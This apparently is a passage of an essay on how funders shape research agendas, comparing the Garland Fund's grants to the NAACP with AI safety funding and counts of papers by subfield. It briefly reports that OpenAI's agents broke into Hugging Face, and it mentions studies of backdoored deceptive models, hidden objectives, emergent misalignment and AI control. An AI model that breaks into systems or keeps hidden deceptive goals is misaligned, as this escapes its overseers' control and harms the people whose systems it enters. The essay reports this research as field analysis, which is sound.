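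In 1931 the Fund told the NAACP that it could not pay the full grant, because its securities had lost much of their value in the Great Depression. The NAACP ultimately received barely $30,000, according to legal historian John Fabian Witt's *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (2022). Charles Hamilton Houston, who became the NAACP's full-time lawyer in 1934, decided that the remaining money could not support national campaigns on both transport and schools, and chose schools. The campaign ended in Brown v. Board of Education, the 1954 decision that made segregated public schools unconstitutional.

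Francis measured the change by counting how often the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940 mentioned violence, labor, education and voting. The minutes mentioned violence most often in every year up to 1931, and mentions of education rose sharply after that.

### Who captured whom

Historians disagree about why the NAACP turned to education. An older account traces the education campaign to W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the organization's magazine and studied school funding in the South in the 1920s. Francis replies that Du Bois was losing influence in the NAACP and that the final grant left out the magazine. The Garland Fund had also paid for Du Bois's study.

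Witt once argued nearly the opposite of Francis. According to Dan Ernst's summary of their debate, *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020), Witt held that the NAACP's leaders had quietly directed the Fund's resources to an agenda they already had. More recently, in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025), Witt called the relationship "mutual remaking". The Fund brought Black organizations and labor unions into contact, and each changed after learning from the other.

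The Fund's directors were also too divided to impose a single preference. Baldwin, the dominant figure on the board, opposed the grant, as did its Communists, who wanted the money to go to other groups. Garland thought the NAACP wasn't radical enough. Johnson belonged both to the NAACP, which received the money, and to the committee that proposed the grant. Witt observes that the Fund's committees had near-absolute sway over grants in their own areas, so a couple of people on a committee may have mattered more than the funder's official priorities.

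Francis has the stronger argument about violence. White's letters, written in the weeks when the plan was taking shape, do not read like those of someone getting their own way. The minutes are weaker evidence, because a board that has just won a grant for school cases will spend its meetings on them, whatever its members think is most urgent. The Fund's losses also contributed a good deal to the decision to concentrate on schools alone. The NAACP's lawyers pursued the campaign for about 25 years, long after the Fund's money had run out, which suggests that many of them came to believe in it.

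None of this shows that the NAACP chose badly. Francis accepts that Brown transformed constitutional law and that the NAACP kept lobbying Congress about lynching. But work on criminal justice and on Black workers' economic rights lost resources to the education campaign. The case is useful to anyone worried about neglected problems because a funder helped bring about a famous success and probably also drew people away from the problem they had thought most urgent.

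### Choosing groups and changing them

Funders can make a movement more moderate by giving money to its moderate groups, even if no group changes. Before the Garland Fund's first grant, no foundation had given to the NAACP and nobody had given it $1,000 or more, because wealthy donors considered it too radical. The more moderate National Urban League had money from five foundations, including Rockefeller and Carnegie. If this had continued, the Urban League could have grown while the NAACP stayed poor, without either changing its views.

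Funders can also change the groups they support. Francis cites Robert Allen's 1969 argument that Ford Foundation money shifted the emphasis of the Congress of Racial Equality, a militant civil rights organization, from Black power to Black capitalism.

The Garland Fund chose 49 of 320 applications in its first round, but after 1929 it designed projects itself and looked for someone to carry them out. Its influence on the NAACP's agenda is much easier to see in the later period. Whether funders select groups or change them matters to anyone who wants to undo the effect. If funders have only selected groups, the unusual ones may still exist, and a new funder with different tastes can help them grow. If funders have changed the groups, the people who knew how to do the old work may have left or lost interest. The two can be hard to separate, since an applicant who knows what a funder likes may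 change the proposal before anyone asks.

Money for one kind of work doesn't always distort an organization's agenda. Witt makes this point about tax rules that favor litigation, and compares the situation to making pie crust. A baker who needs flour and butter in a fixed ratio will respond to cheaper flour by making more crust, not by changing the recipe. Similarly, a subsidy changes an organization's mix of work only if people think one kind of work can replace another, or if they disagree about the right mix and the subsidy strengthens one side. AI safety researchers disagree a great deal about the right mix, so grants for particular kinds of research probably affect which side wins.

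### Financial firms under the same regulators

*Approaching Emergent Risks*, the interview study of British financial firms, is a small test of whether organizations under shared regulation respond to AI in the same way. The researcher spoke to one person at each of nine firms in the summer of 2023. All nine agreed that AI could strain their existing methods of managing risk and that there was no established best practice for dealing with it.

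The interviews suggest that whether a firm changed its controls depended largely on what it used AI for, although institutional theorists would expect firms in this position to copy each other. Eight of the nine firms used AI. Four had added it to models or processes they already ran, and they kept their existing controls. The other four used it for new purposes, such as automated financial advice, and adapted their controls, for example with more frequent audits or teams that mixed AI developers with risk specialists.

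Firms in both groups had people checking the AI systems' output, and interviewees in the second group credited strict regulation for their firms' careful handling of data. This looks like coercive pressure producing a common minimum, with each firm adding whatever its own uses required. However, none of the interviewees worked in a risk team, and there were no unregulated firms to compare, so there is no way to tell how much of the common minimum the firms would have adopted without regulation.

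### What carries over to AI safety

The statistical approach probably won't work for AI safety because the field has far too few organizations. If the true correlation between some pressure and similarity is about 0.1, as in Heugens and Lander's averages, a researcher would need roughly 780 organizations for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Francis's approach is more promising because it requires only one organization with good records. A researcher would learn more about pressure from early drafts of grant proposals and emails between grantmakers and applicants than from any count of published papers.

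In Francis's account, funders should have the most influence when an organization is young, when few funders exist, or when its finances are shaky. This seems to apply to AI safety, where many nonprofits are young and new ones often have few places to ask for money. Funders can also have influence with little money. The Garland Fund's $30,000, spread over several years, helped set a direction that lasted for decades.

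The evidence on performance is hard to apply to research aimed at superintelligence, which has no early results comparable to the enrollment, reputation and share prices that outsiders can observe within a few years. The studies suggest that a conventional safety nonprofit will find it easier to win approval, and perhaps money, but they don't show whether its research will be any better. Groups that test current models are more like the colleges, because the companies and governments that use their results can tell fairly soon whether the tests are useful.

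AI also changes much faster than anything in these studies. Lynching and segregated schools were both serious problems throughout the years that Francis examined, so it is reasonable to look to funding for the cause of the NAACP's shift. An AI safety group that changes its agenda over two years may have a new funder, but it will also have seen several generations of new models. A before-and-after comparison of one group can't separate the effects of the two. It would help to check whether groups whose funding stayed the same also changed direction over the same period.

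## Where the money comes from and what it supports

DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organizations with fewer funders to choose from would be more alike. AI safety looks like a good place to test this because many of its nonprofits have relied for about ten years on one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

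### How big is the biggest funder?

Coefficient Giving does not publish its share of AI safety philanthropy. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says only that Coefficient and Good Ventures have a "concentrated share".

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants or grantmaking jobs, has the most useful recent figures. It lists $400 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025, nearly three quarters of the total for all the grantmakers in its table. Coefficient expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, but its share would fall to about 56 percent because others are growing faster. Many of the entries are guesses. The $400 million covers only public grants, and some money is counted twice because one listed funder gave it to another. The table omits governments and the companies' own research budgets.

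Other estimates of Coefficient's share are much lower. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the money behind independent AI safety groups, puts it at 30 to 40 percent of funding from all sources, based on $336 million in Coefficient grants since 2017. Longterm Wiki traces the $336 million to an outsider's analysis that stops in 2024, before Coefficient's largest years. The essay also at one point mistakes the $336 million for Coefficient's giving to every cause. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts Coefficient's giving to all causes at more than $8 billion since 2014.

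### A dataset of 323 events

The most ambitious attempt to track funding over time is a 2026 dataset of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026. Each row records one event, such as a grant or the founding of an organization, with its date, research direction, source and the compiler's confidence in it. The compiler worked from grant announcements, tax filings, government pages and archived websites, and found about $764 million across 79 grants. The dataset tallies venture capital, pledges and organizations' budgets separately to avoid double counting.

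Open Philanthropy is the largest funder in the dataset, with $177 million. The UK's AI Security Institute is second with $159 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is third with $144 million. Another British agency, ARIA, accounts for $74 million. Until 2023 nearly all the money came from philanthropists. Then several governments started programs within about two years, and government money now makes up 44 percent of the total.

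The compiler acknowledges several limitations in the dataset. Some government figures are announced budgets, which agencies may not have spent yet. Recent years are more complete than early ones because the compiler searched them more thoroughly. The dataset has no separate column for grant recipients, and its explanations of why funding shifted are the compiler's own interpretation.

The dataset's coverage seems to me the larger problem. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 226 grants from Coefficient in 2025 alone, while the dataset has 79 from all funders. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* puts the lifetime grants of one small grantmaker, the Long-Term Future Fund, at just under $35 million. The dataset has $6 million from that fund, though the fund also paid for work on other risks. Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy was $9 billion to $15 billion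 in 2023, about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. This implies at least $450 million for AI safety in one year, more than the dataset has from philanthropists in two decades.

Government money grew sharply from 2023, but the compiler's claim that it overtook philanthropy is doubtful. Coefficient's public grants in 2025 came to more than all the government money in the dataset, even though some of that money covers several years.

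Dividing one set of numbers by another gives almost any share one likes:

| What counts as the field's money | Coefficient's part | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, 2025 | $400 million | about 73% |
| The same, expected for 2026 | $1 billion | about 56% |
| All grants in the event dataset | $177 million | 23% |
| Philanthropic grants in the event dataset | $177 million | 43% |
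| The same, using Coefficient's annual totals | $305 million | 56% |

The philanthropic shares matter most for the prediction about uniformity, because a nonprofit usually can't replace a lost grant with money from a government institute's budget. One funder has supplied roughly half to three quarters of the philanthropic money.

### The missing interpretability money

The compiler also compared grants with papers and found large mismatches. Interpretability had only $1.04 million in grants but about 37 times as many papers as the average ratio of papers to dollars would predict. Governance and agent foundations had fewer papers than their funding would predict.

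The $1 million figure for interpretability mostly reflects how funders label their grants. Each grant gets one research direction, but many grants pay for an entire organization. Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a three-year grant of $28.7 million from Coefficient to the nonprofit FAR.AI to expand its technical research team. If 4 percent of a grant like that went to interpretability, it would more than double the dataset's total for that direction. The figure is therefore weak evidence against the view that funders decide what researchers study, even though interpretability is one of the most popular directions in the field.

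AI companies also employ many of the researchers, whose salaries are not grants. Goodfire, the interpretability startup, raised $50 million from investors, which the compiler counted separately as venture capital. These numbers don't show whether philanthropists neglected interpretability or funded much of it under other categories.

### How a funder could shape a field

Funders can influence research indirectly. Applicants use grant criteria to judge what is worth proposing, and a call for proposals on a particular topic influences them more strongly. In AI safety, though, applicants often don't know the criteria and have to guess what the funder likes. A leader of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, complained that the five largest institutional funders scored most governance applications without a written standard. This person had hired staff without knowing how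 many meetings with officials or changes to legislation the funders expected for $2 million.

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, reported in July 2026 that he had been in strategy meetings where organizations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is direct evidence that organizations anticipate a funder's reaction, which a grants database doesn't record. But he did not name the organizations or say that they worked on AI safety, and Coefficient funds many other causes. Lewars runs a donor advisory firm and a small global health fund, both of which could gain if donors spread their money more widely. He acknowledged this conflict of interest and told readers to discount his advice accordingly.

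Coefficient has also begun to design more projects itself. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a Coefficient employee, describes how staff identify a gap, look for a founder and help the new organization start. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for this. Its list of gaps includes a credible scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors.

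The Garland Fund made a similar change before its large grant to the NAACP. Coefficient, though, is looking for things that nobody else is doing, so its new approach could make the field more varied. But its staff can only fill gaps they notice. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for open applications on the grounds that they bring in "projects nobody thought to ask for". It was part of an effort to raise money for such a fund, but the argument is a good one.

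A funder's choice of which groups to support can have the same effect on the field as influencing the groups it funds. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, asked Coefficient for $1 million and did not get it. In a postmortem, he described the field as having "effectively one big funder", and he thought this resulted in too little of the work the field most needs. However, AI companies had released features similar to his tools, and a funder might reasonably have declined for that reason.

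Coefficient Giving lists a wide range of projects it supports, including Redwood's research on AI control, a test of models' hacking skills, formal verification of AI-written code, and work on controls built into computer chips. This range counts against the simple version of the prediction, in which one funder produces one agenda. If Coefficient makes the field more uniform, the effect is more likely to show up as many groups leaving out the same kinds of work. Agent foundations is a possible example, since *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* reports that Coefficient considers most work in that area below its funding bar.

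Coefficient's staff admit they were slow to act on their own view that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile. A small independent fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already making grants in the area while Coefficient caught up.

### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started making grants in February 2022. The event dataset lists $18.7 million in named AI safety grants from the fund, and estimates of the full amount are around $32 million. The money stopped when FTX collapsed that November, and some recipients had to give back what they had received. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud.

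FTX's collapse left Open Philanthropy with one fewer rival. Redwood had received $6.6 million from FTX only four months earlier. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10.7 million in 2022 and about half that in 2023. If concentrated funding makes organizations alike, research agendas should have become more conventional after the collapse, but Redwood developed its AI control agenda during this period, when such work was unusual.

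Redwood's revenue fell from about $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It kept its researchers and spent its reserves. Nonprofits often record a multi-year grant all at once, so a year with almost no revenue doesn't necessarily mean that a funder left. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient by September 2026.

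A dominant funder can evidently help an unusual idea become conventional. Redwood pursued a new idea, control, while depending on Coefficient for most of its funding. It probably helped that Coefficient liked the idea. Coefficient's staff now describe control as one of the most promising directions, and the UK's AI Security Institute has taken it up.

The FTX collapse is a poor natural experiment, though, because any change in the field's research in 2023 could have had several causes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, and within a year governments had begun to set up safety institutes. SFF also raised its grants from $18 million in 2022 to $42 million in 2023, which made up for some of the lost funding.

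### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work because it no longer wanted to support them. Unlike FTX, it still had its money, and it continued to increase its AI giving. Other grants were harder to make for practical reasons. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* explains that foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, and that many think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear influenced by an American organization.

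Coefficient's staff sometimes find projects they consider excellent but Good Ventures won't fund. They give some conservative groups working on AI policy as an example. Better results won't help such a group get Good Ventures' money, so it has to find another donor or become a different kind of group.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, was among the groups that lost Good Ventures' support, but it continued with money from other donors. In 2026 its head, Oliver Habryka, announced a new grantmaking program called Lightcone Commons, which the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts will give away $20 million that year. Its initial funders include Tallinn and Moskovitz, so some of Moskovitz's money is again going to a Lightcone program.

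Good Ventures also stopped funding work on wild animal welfare, a cause unrelated to AI. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out which causes do the most good, and it has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its AI safety grantees also want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source. Each dollar another donor gives such a group therefore allows Good Ventures to give about one dollar more.

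Lightcone, an unconventional group with a well-known website and wealthy friends, has outlasted the loss of its main funder. Groups that closed quietly, or changed their plans to keep their grants, would be much harder to find, so we can't infer much from Lightcone about how often unconventional groups survive such a loss.

### One large funder or several

Lewars would prefer two separate Coefficient Givings to one twice its current size. A single program officer can now more or less decide whether an organization survives, and if that officer has a blind spot, often nobody else has enough money to correct it. A scandal or a fall in one donor's wealth could damage the whole field at once. Different grant sizes also call for different methods, since a $100,000 grant to a new project needs a quick decision and a $100 million grant needs a careful one.

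Having more funders also has drawbacks. Two funders may pay for the same thing by mistake, or spend time coordinating to avoid it. Experienced grantmakers are also scarce. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the Coefficient staff member expected a new hire to direct more than $30 million in the first year and said that hiring rounds often ended with fewer hires than planned. New funders might just hire grantmakers away from Coefficient.

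One commenter doubted that the shortage was so severe. SFF hires people temporarily, and they give millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The commenter asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if this works. The staff member replied that a good group may still need money because it wants other donors, further spending falls below Coefficient's bar, or nobody has had time to look at it again. Designing new projects also takes far more time than answering applications.

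Having several funders might not add much variety either if they all hire the same sort of people, a source of similarity that DiMaggio and Powell call normative pressure. Another commenter noticed that the staff member's four examples of early-career hires had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. The Center for AI Policy leader who complained about unwritten criteria looked up the AI safety staff at five large funders and found nobody with grantmaking experience outside effective altruism.

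The most serious objection to having many funders is that one of them will back a harmful project. Suppose each funder independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9ⁿ for n funders, which is 10 percent with one funder, 41 percent with five, and 79 percent with fifteen. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic person who can act alone decides for everybody.

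But the same calculation applies to good projects that most people underrate. If each funder has a 10 percent chance of recognizing the value of a strange piece of alignment theory, it is much more likely to get support with fifteen funders than with one. Adding funders therefore makes more sense for work that can do little harm if it fails, such as most mathematics, than for work that could speed up dangerous AI or start a political backlash. If funders shared their assessments, both harmful projects and underrated good ones would be less likely to get funded. A single funder can also make a grant that people regret. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, which one commenter on the Coefficient post called "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

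On balance, Lewars seems right that a handful of large funders would be better than one, at least if they don't all hire from the same few places. His estimate is fewer than fifteen.

### Money from AI companies

More large donors are likely, because AI companies have made their founders and staff very rich. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate channels for giving. Anthropic has put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. The seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

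None of this is AI safety funding yet. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided who will get the money. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work also has commercial value. It suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Still, 1 percent of the employees' pledges and matches would exceed the total that the grantmakers in the bulletin gave to AI safety in 2025.

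The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has already started giving. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates its 2026 AI safety funding at $250 million, but the relevant program, AI Resilience, includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation also supports other causes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million.

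Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said in July that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as this money arrives. The field may soon leave the conditions under which the theory predicts the most uniformity. But AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) points out that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. The new donors may therefore have much the same tastes as the old one. Employees might also prefer to fund the kinds of research they do at work, or they might decide that their employer already funds that research and support something else.

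The new money also creates a conflict of interest, since some potential recipients investigate AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of this kind is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares would lose money if a grantee's report made the price fall.

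Existing groups have ties like this. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, gets most of its funding from Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that Anthropic consistently comes first in the ratings, but that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and has worked at the company since January 2025. The essay found no evidence that this had affected any grants.

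The ratings suggest that a group can take money from a donor with a financial interest in its work and still be critical. Pressure would be harder to detect in work that never begins, such as a study of whether AI companies should exist in their present form. Donors could reduce this conflict of interest by selling their shares before they give, so that a grantee's findings no longer affect their wealth. Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, by contrast, holds Anthropic's own stock, and the board may add more as the company's value rises.

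A group can also refuse this kind of money and still depend on the companies. METR diversified its donors, but it can test unreleased models only when their developers give it access.

### What grant records cannot show

Francis could trace the Garland Fund's influence only because letters and early budgets had survived. AI safety has many lists of grants but almost nothing like those letters. Applicants' early drafts are private, and so are most refusals. If somebody dropped an idea because they thought Coefficient probably wouldn't like it, the idea may never have been written down.

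The records also don't show how recipients used general support, and they exclude the companies' own research, which may be the largest expense. Even complete records would not show whether funders influenced recipients' agendas or chose recipients who already agreed with them.

Funders could help settle this by letting researchers study their old applications. Applications that narrowly succeeded or failed would be the most informative, because the two groups of applicants should have been similar beforehand. If the funded applicants later moved closer to the funder's interests than the rejected applicants did, money probably changed their agendas. If the funded applicants kept their agendas while the rejected ones closed, the funder mainly selected which agendas survived.

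## What the published research covers

Papers are a better guide than grants to what researchers work on, because a paper usually has one main topic, while a grant often funds a whole organization. Since 2024, several people have counted and sorted AI safety papers. Their counts show which directions get the most attention, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the field is narrowing, because they cover different sets of papers and use different categories.

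### Safety at the big conferences

A 2026 project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large, competitive machine learning conferences held annually. The model sorted the papers by title and abstract into AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities, then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields.

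The number of accepted safety papers grew from nine in 2019 (0.3 percent of all accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3 percent), even though NeurIPS had not yet taken place that year. It more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 101 to 370.

| Subfield | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 13% |
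| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1% |
| Five others combined | 27 | 1% |

The last row includes nine papers on control and five on model organisms. These numbers are far too low to reflect how much work people do on either. At least five major organizations work on control, but safety researchers often publish reports, workshop papers and forum posts, which the project did not count. The project also gave each paper only one label, so if researchers train a model to deceive and then try to detect the deception with an interpretability method, their paper might count only as interpretability.

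The figure for agent foundations has the same problem. Much of that work has appeared on forums, and reviewers at a machine learning conference may not want papers without experiments. The table is good evidence that agent foundations has little standing in mainstream machine learning, but weaker evidence of how many people work on it.

### Who writes these papers

Most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety organizations. The project searched the papers' opening pages and acknowledgments for a list of safety organizations, fellowships and funders. It found a connection for five of the nine papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 it could retrieve from 2026. The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would make little difference.

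A change in the mix of conference papers therefore doesn't show that AI safety organizations have changed their agendas. A university group that switches from studying how to fool image classifiers to studying how to fool chatbots adds to the count of safety papers without otherwise joining the field. A fairer test would compare the roughly 600 papers with a known connection to the field with the 1,700 or so without one. If the connected papers covered fewer subfields, the pressure would more likely come from within the safety field than from academic machine learning.

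Coefficient Giving also has less direct reach here than its share of grants might suggest. It appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, about 5 percent of the total, though that is still twelve times as many as the next philanthropic funder. AI companies seem to have more influence than the number of papers they lead would suggest. Google DeepMind led 42 papers but had at least one author on 107, because company researchers often mentor or collaborate on projects that others run.

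Academic careers might explain some of the concentration. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post about a separate database of nearly 4,000 papers, argues that most of them are not substantive and that their authors mainly want novel results that other academics will cite. This resembles DiMaggio and Powell's prediction that people carry their discipline's idea of a good problem into their jobs. However, the post's author was new to the field, offered this as an impression, and did not count anything to support it.

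### What three companies published

Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into 11 categories. Better use of human feedback accounted for 31 papers (39 percent), interpretability for 19 (24 percent), robustness for ten and safety evaluations for nine. The other seven categories had 11 papers in total, with none on multi-agent safety or control.

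Companies don't publish all their research, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind. They considered whether the research would improve the company's reputation with customers and potential employees, help it comply with present or future regulation, or make its products more useful.

Human feedback does well on all three. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult someone or explain how to commit a crime, and much more helpful generally. But the category also includes speculative methods, such as debate, that need years of further work. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that produce benefits sooner.

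Companies' reasons for doing interpretability research are less obvious. Few customers notice it, but it impresses the technical people companies want to hire. It could help a company comply with laws that require explanations of automated decisions, although it might also encourage governments to pass such laws. Understanding a model better should eventually help engineers improve it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so its values and history may explain the number of papers better than incentives shared by all three companies.

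Research on model organisms, which are simple models with a deliberate flaw, carries several risks for a company and teaches its engineers little about how to make a better product. A headline about a company building a deceptive AI could alarm the public, and the results could give regulators a reason to act. If a product later caused harm, a court might find the company negligent because its own research had shown the danger.

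This analysis amounts to institutional theory, though it doesn't use the term. Regulation and an employer's demand for useful products are both coercive pressures, and a good reputation is much the same as legitimacy. Delaney and colleagues mentioned that employees' and leaders' own values might also matter but left them out, partly because they expected companies to become more driven by profit.

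The count of papers is incomplete. In the online discussion of the study, a reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work said that about half of it was missing. One of the researchers replied that they had looked for papers with certain keywords in their titles and papers linked from company websites, and that the missing papers were in neither group. The researchers decided not to add the missing papers because correcting the figures for only one company would have been inconsistent.

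### How the forecast turned out

Delaney and colleagues forecast that companies' incentives to pursue model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design would grow little in the next few years. One possible exception was Anthropic, which they thought might continue with model organisms because its researchers had pioneered them.

Anthropic continued to study deception in models after its *Sleeper Agents* paper of January 2024, which showed that models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after safety training. In March 2025 the company published an exercise in which some researchers hid an objective in a model and others tried to uncover it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also lists an Anthropic study that tested lie detectors on a collection of dishonest models.

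The forecast was more clearly wrong about OpenAI. Arb Research lists two of OpenAI's 2025 papers on how misalignment spreads, including one on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly much more widely. Arb also reports that OpenAI was planning a team for misalignment research. Judging by the titles on the list, the forecast was right about Google DeepMind, since none of that company's titles clearly refers to a deliberately flawed model. The forecast was also right to make an exception of the third company.

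The forecast was more accurate for the other two neglected areas, multi-agent safety and safety by design. None of the titles Arb Research lists for the three companies is clearly about either. But the list includes only selected outputs, and Delaney and colleagues had already noticed that Google DeepMind did relevant multi-agent work without calling it safety.

They also expected companies to take up control if outside researchers showed it was promising. A reader of the study had asked why it didn't list control as a neglected area, since companies had published nothing on it and seemed to have little to gain from it. By late 2025 all three companies were working on control, and Anthropic had a team for it. Redwood's ideas evidently spread to companies that had no strong commercial reason to go first. This could be shared learning or imitation, but regulation and customer demand are unlikely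 explanations.

Model organisms may have become more attractive because the expected drawbacks did not appear. The reader who asked about control also pointed out that the research could weaken the case for regulation if flawed models turned out to be hard to create. The employees' values that Delaney and colleagues left out may instead explain the change. Almost none of this would have been visible in conference papers, since the three conferences accepted only five papers on model organisms from anyone in eight years.

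### Measuring concentration

Complaints that everyone works on the same thing are easier to check with a single measure of concentration. One such measure is the effective number of directions. Take each direction's share of the papers, square the shares, add them up, and divide 1 by the result:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

The sum in brackets is the chance that two papers picked at random are about the same direction. If a field has five directions with equal numbers of papers, N is 5. If nearly all the papers are about one direction, N is close to 1, no matter how many other directions have a paper or two.

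The company papers are about as concentrated as if the companies had divided them equally among four of the 11 categories. The squares of the paper counts by category (31, 19, 10, 9, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1) add up to 1,530. Dividing that by the square of the total, 80², gives 0.239, and 1 divided by 0.239 is about 4.2. Missing papers hardly affect this number. Seven more on interpretability would lower it only to 4.1.

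The same calculation for the conference papers gives 6.1 of 17 subfields. The difference between the two figures could come entirely from how the projects defined their categories, so it doesn't establish that companies have narrower interests than the wider research community. Delaney and colleagues put debate and ordinary feedback training in one category, while the conference project separated scalable oversight from alignment training, and adversarial robustness from red-teaming. Merging each of these pairs lowers the conference figure to about 4.5. The two sets of papers also cover different years.

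To show convergence, a study would have to apply the same categories to the same kind of papers each year and find that N falls. The conference project is the best available source for this because its label for every paper is public, so anyone can calculate N for each year. Its summary suggests that the field may have become more varied. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, and scheming and deception all grew from almost nothing. Without those three, N for the whole period would be 5.4. But interpretability might also have become more dominant in recent years, which would lower N.

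A simple yearly calculation would also be misleading, because nine papers can't represent 17 subfields. If the true mix of topics were the same every year and matched the total for all eight years, the formula would still give about 4 for the nine papers of 2019 and 6.1 for the 999 of 2026. The field would appear to have broadened when its mix of topics hadn't changed. Calculating the chance that two different papers share a subfield corrects for this. If the subfields have n₁, n₂, and so on papers, and the total is T, this chance is the sum of n(n − 1) over all subfields, divided by T(T − 1). Dividing 1 by this chance gives a corrected N, though the 2019 figure would still be very uncertain.

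Counting papers can also understate how concentrated researchers are. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment (repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs) and 10 to 50 on unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model), yet it lists 18 outputs for each. Most of the people working on iterative alignment are on companies' product training teams, which have less reason to publish. The effective number of directions would probably be much lower if it were calculated from people instead of papers.

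### From foundations to experiments

The dataset of 323 events goes back further than the counts of papers and shows a much larger change. Foundations and strategy, which includes agent foundations, forecasting and broad thinking about humanity's future, fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026. Technical safety rose to about 60 percent.

These percentages come from very different totals. The dataset has nine events for the first period, so 67 percent is six events. It has 82 for the last period, leaving out grants and other money, so 6 percent is about five. On these figures, work on foundations stayed small while other work grew. But the dataset is less complete for the early years and counts a single paper the same as a new institute, so even the raw numbers are a poor measure of activity.

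The compiler also counted preprints (papers that researchers post online before review) by searching for keywords. Between 2021 and 2025, preprints on interpretability increased about tenfold, from 69 to 657, while all safety preprints increased about elevenfold, from 351 to 3,813. These counts give no sign that interpretability was crowding out other safety research, though the two searches used different terms and researchers may adopt a popular term without changing what they do.

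Preprints on learning from human preferences rose much faster, from 25 to 1,777. The technique began as safety research, and companies now use it as a standard part of building chatbots. This makes convergence harder to measure, because people may stop calling a method safety research once it is ordinary engineering. A count of safety papers will then leave out something nearly every company does.

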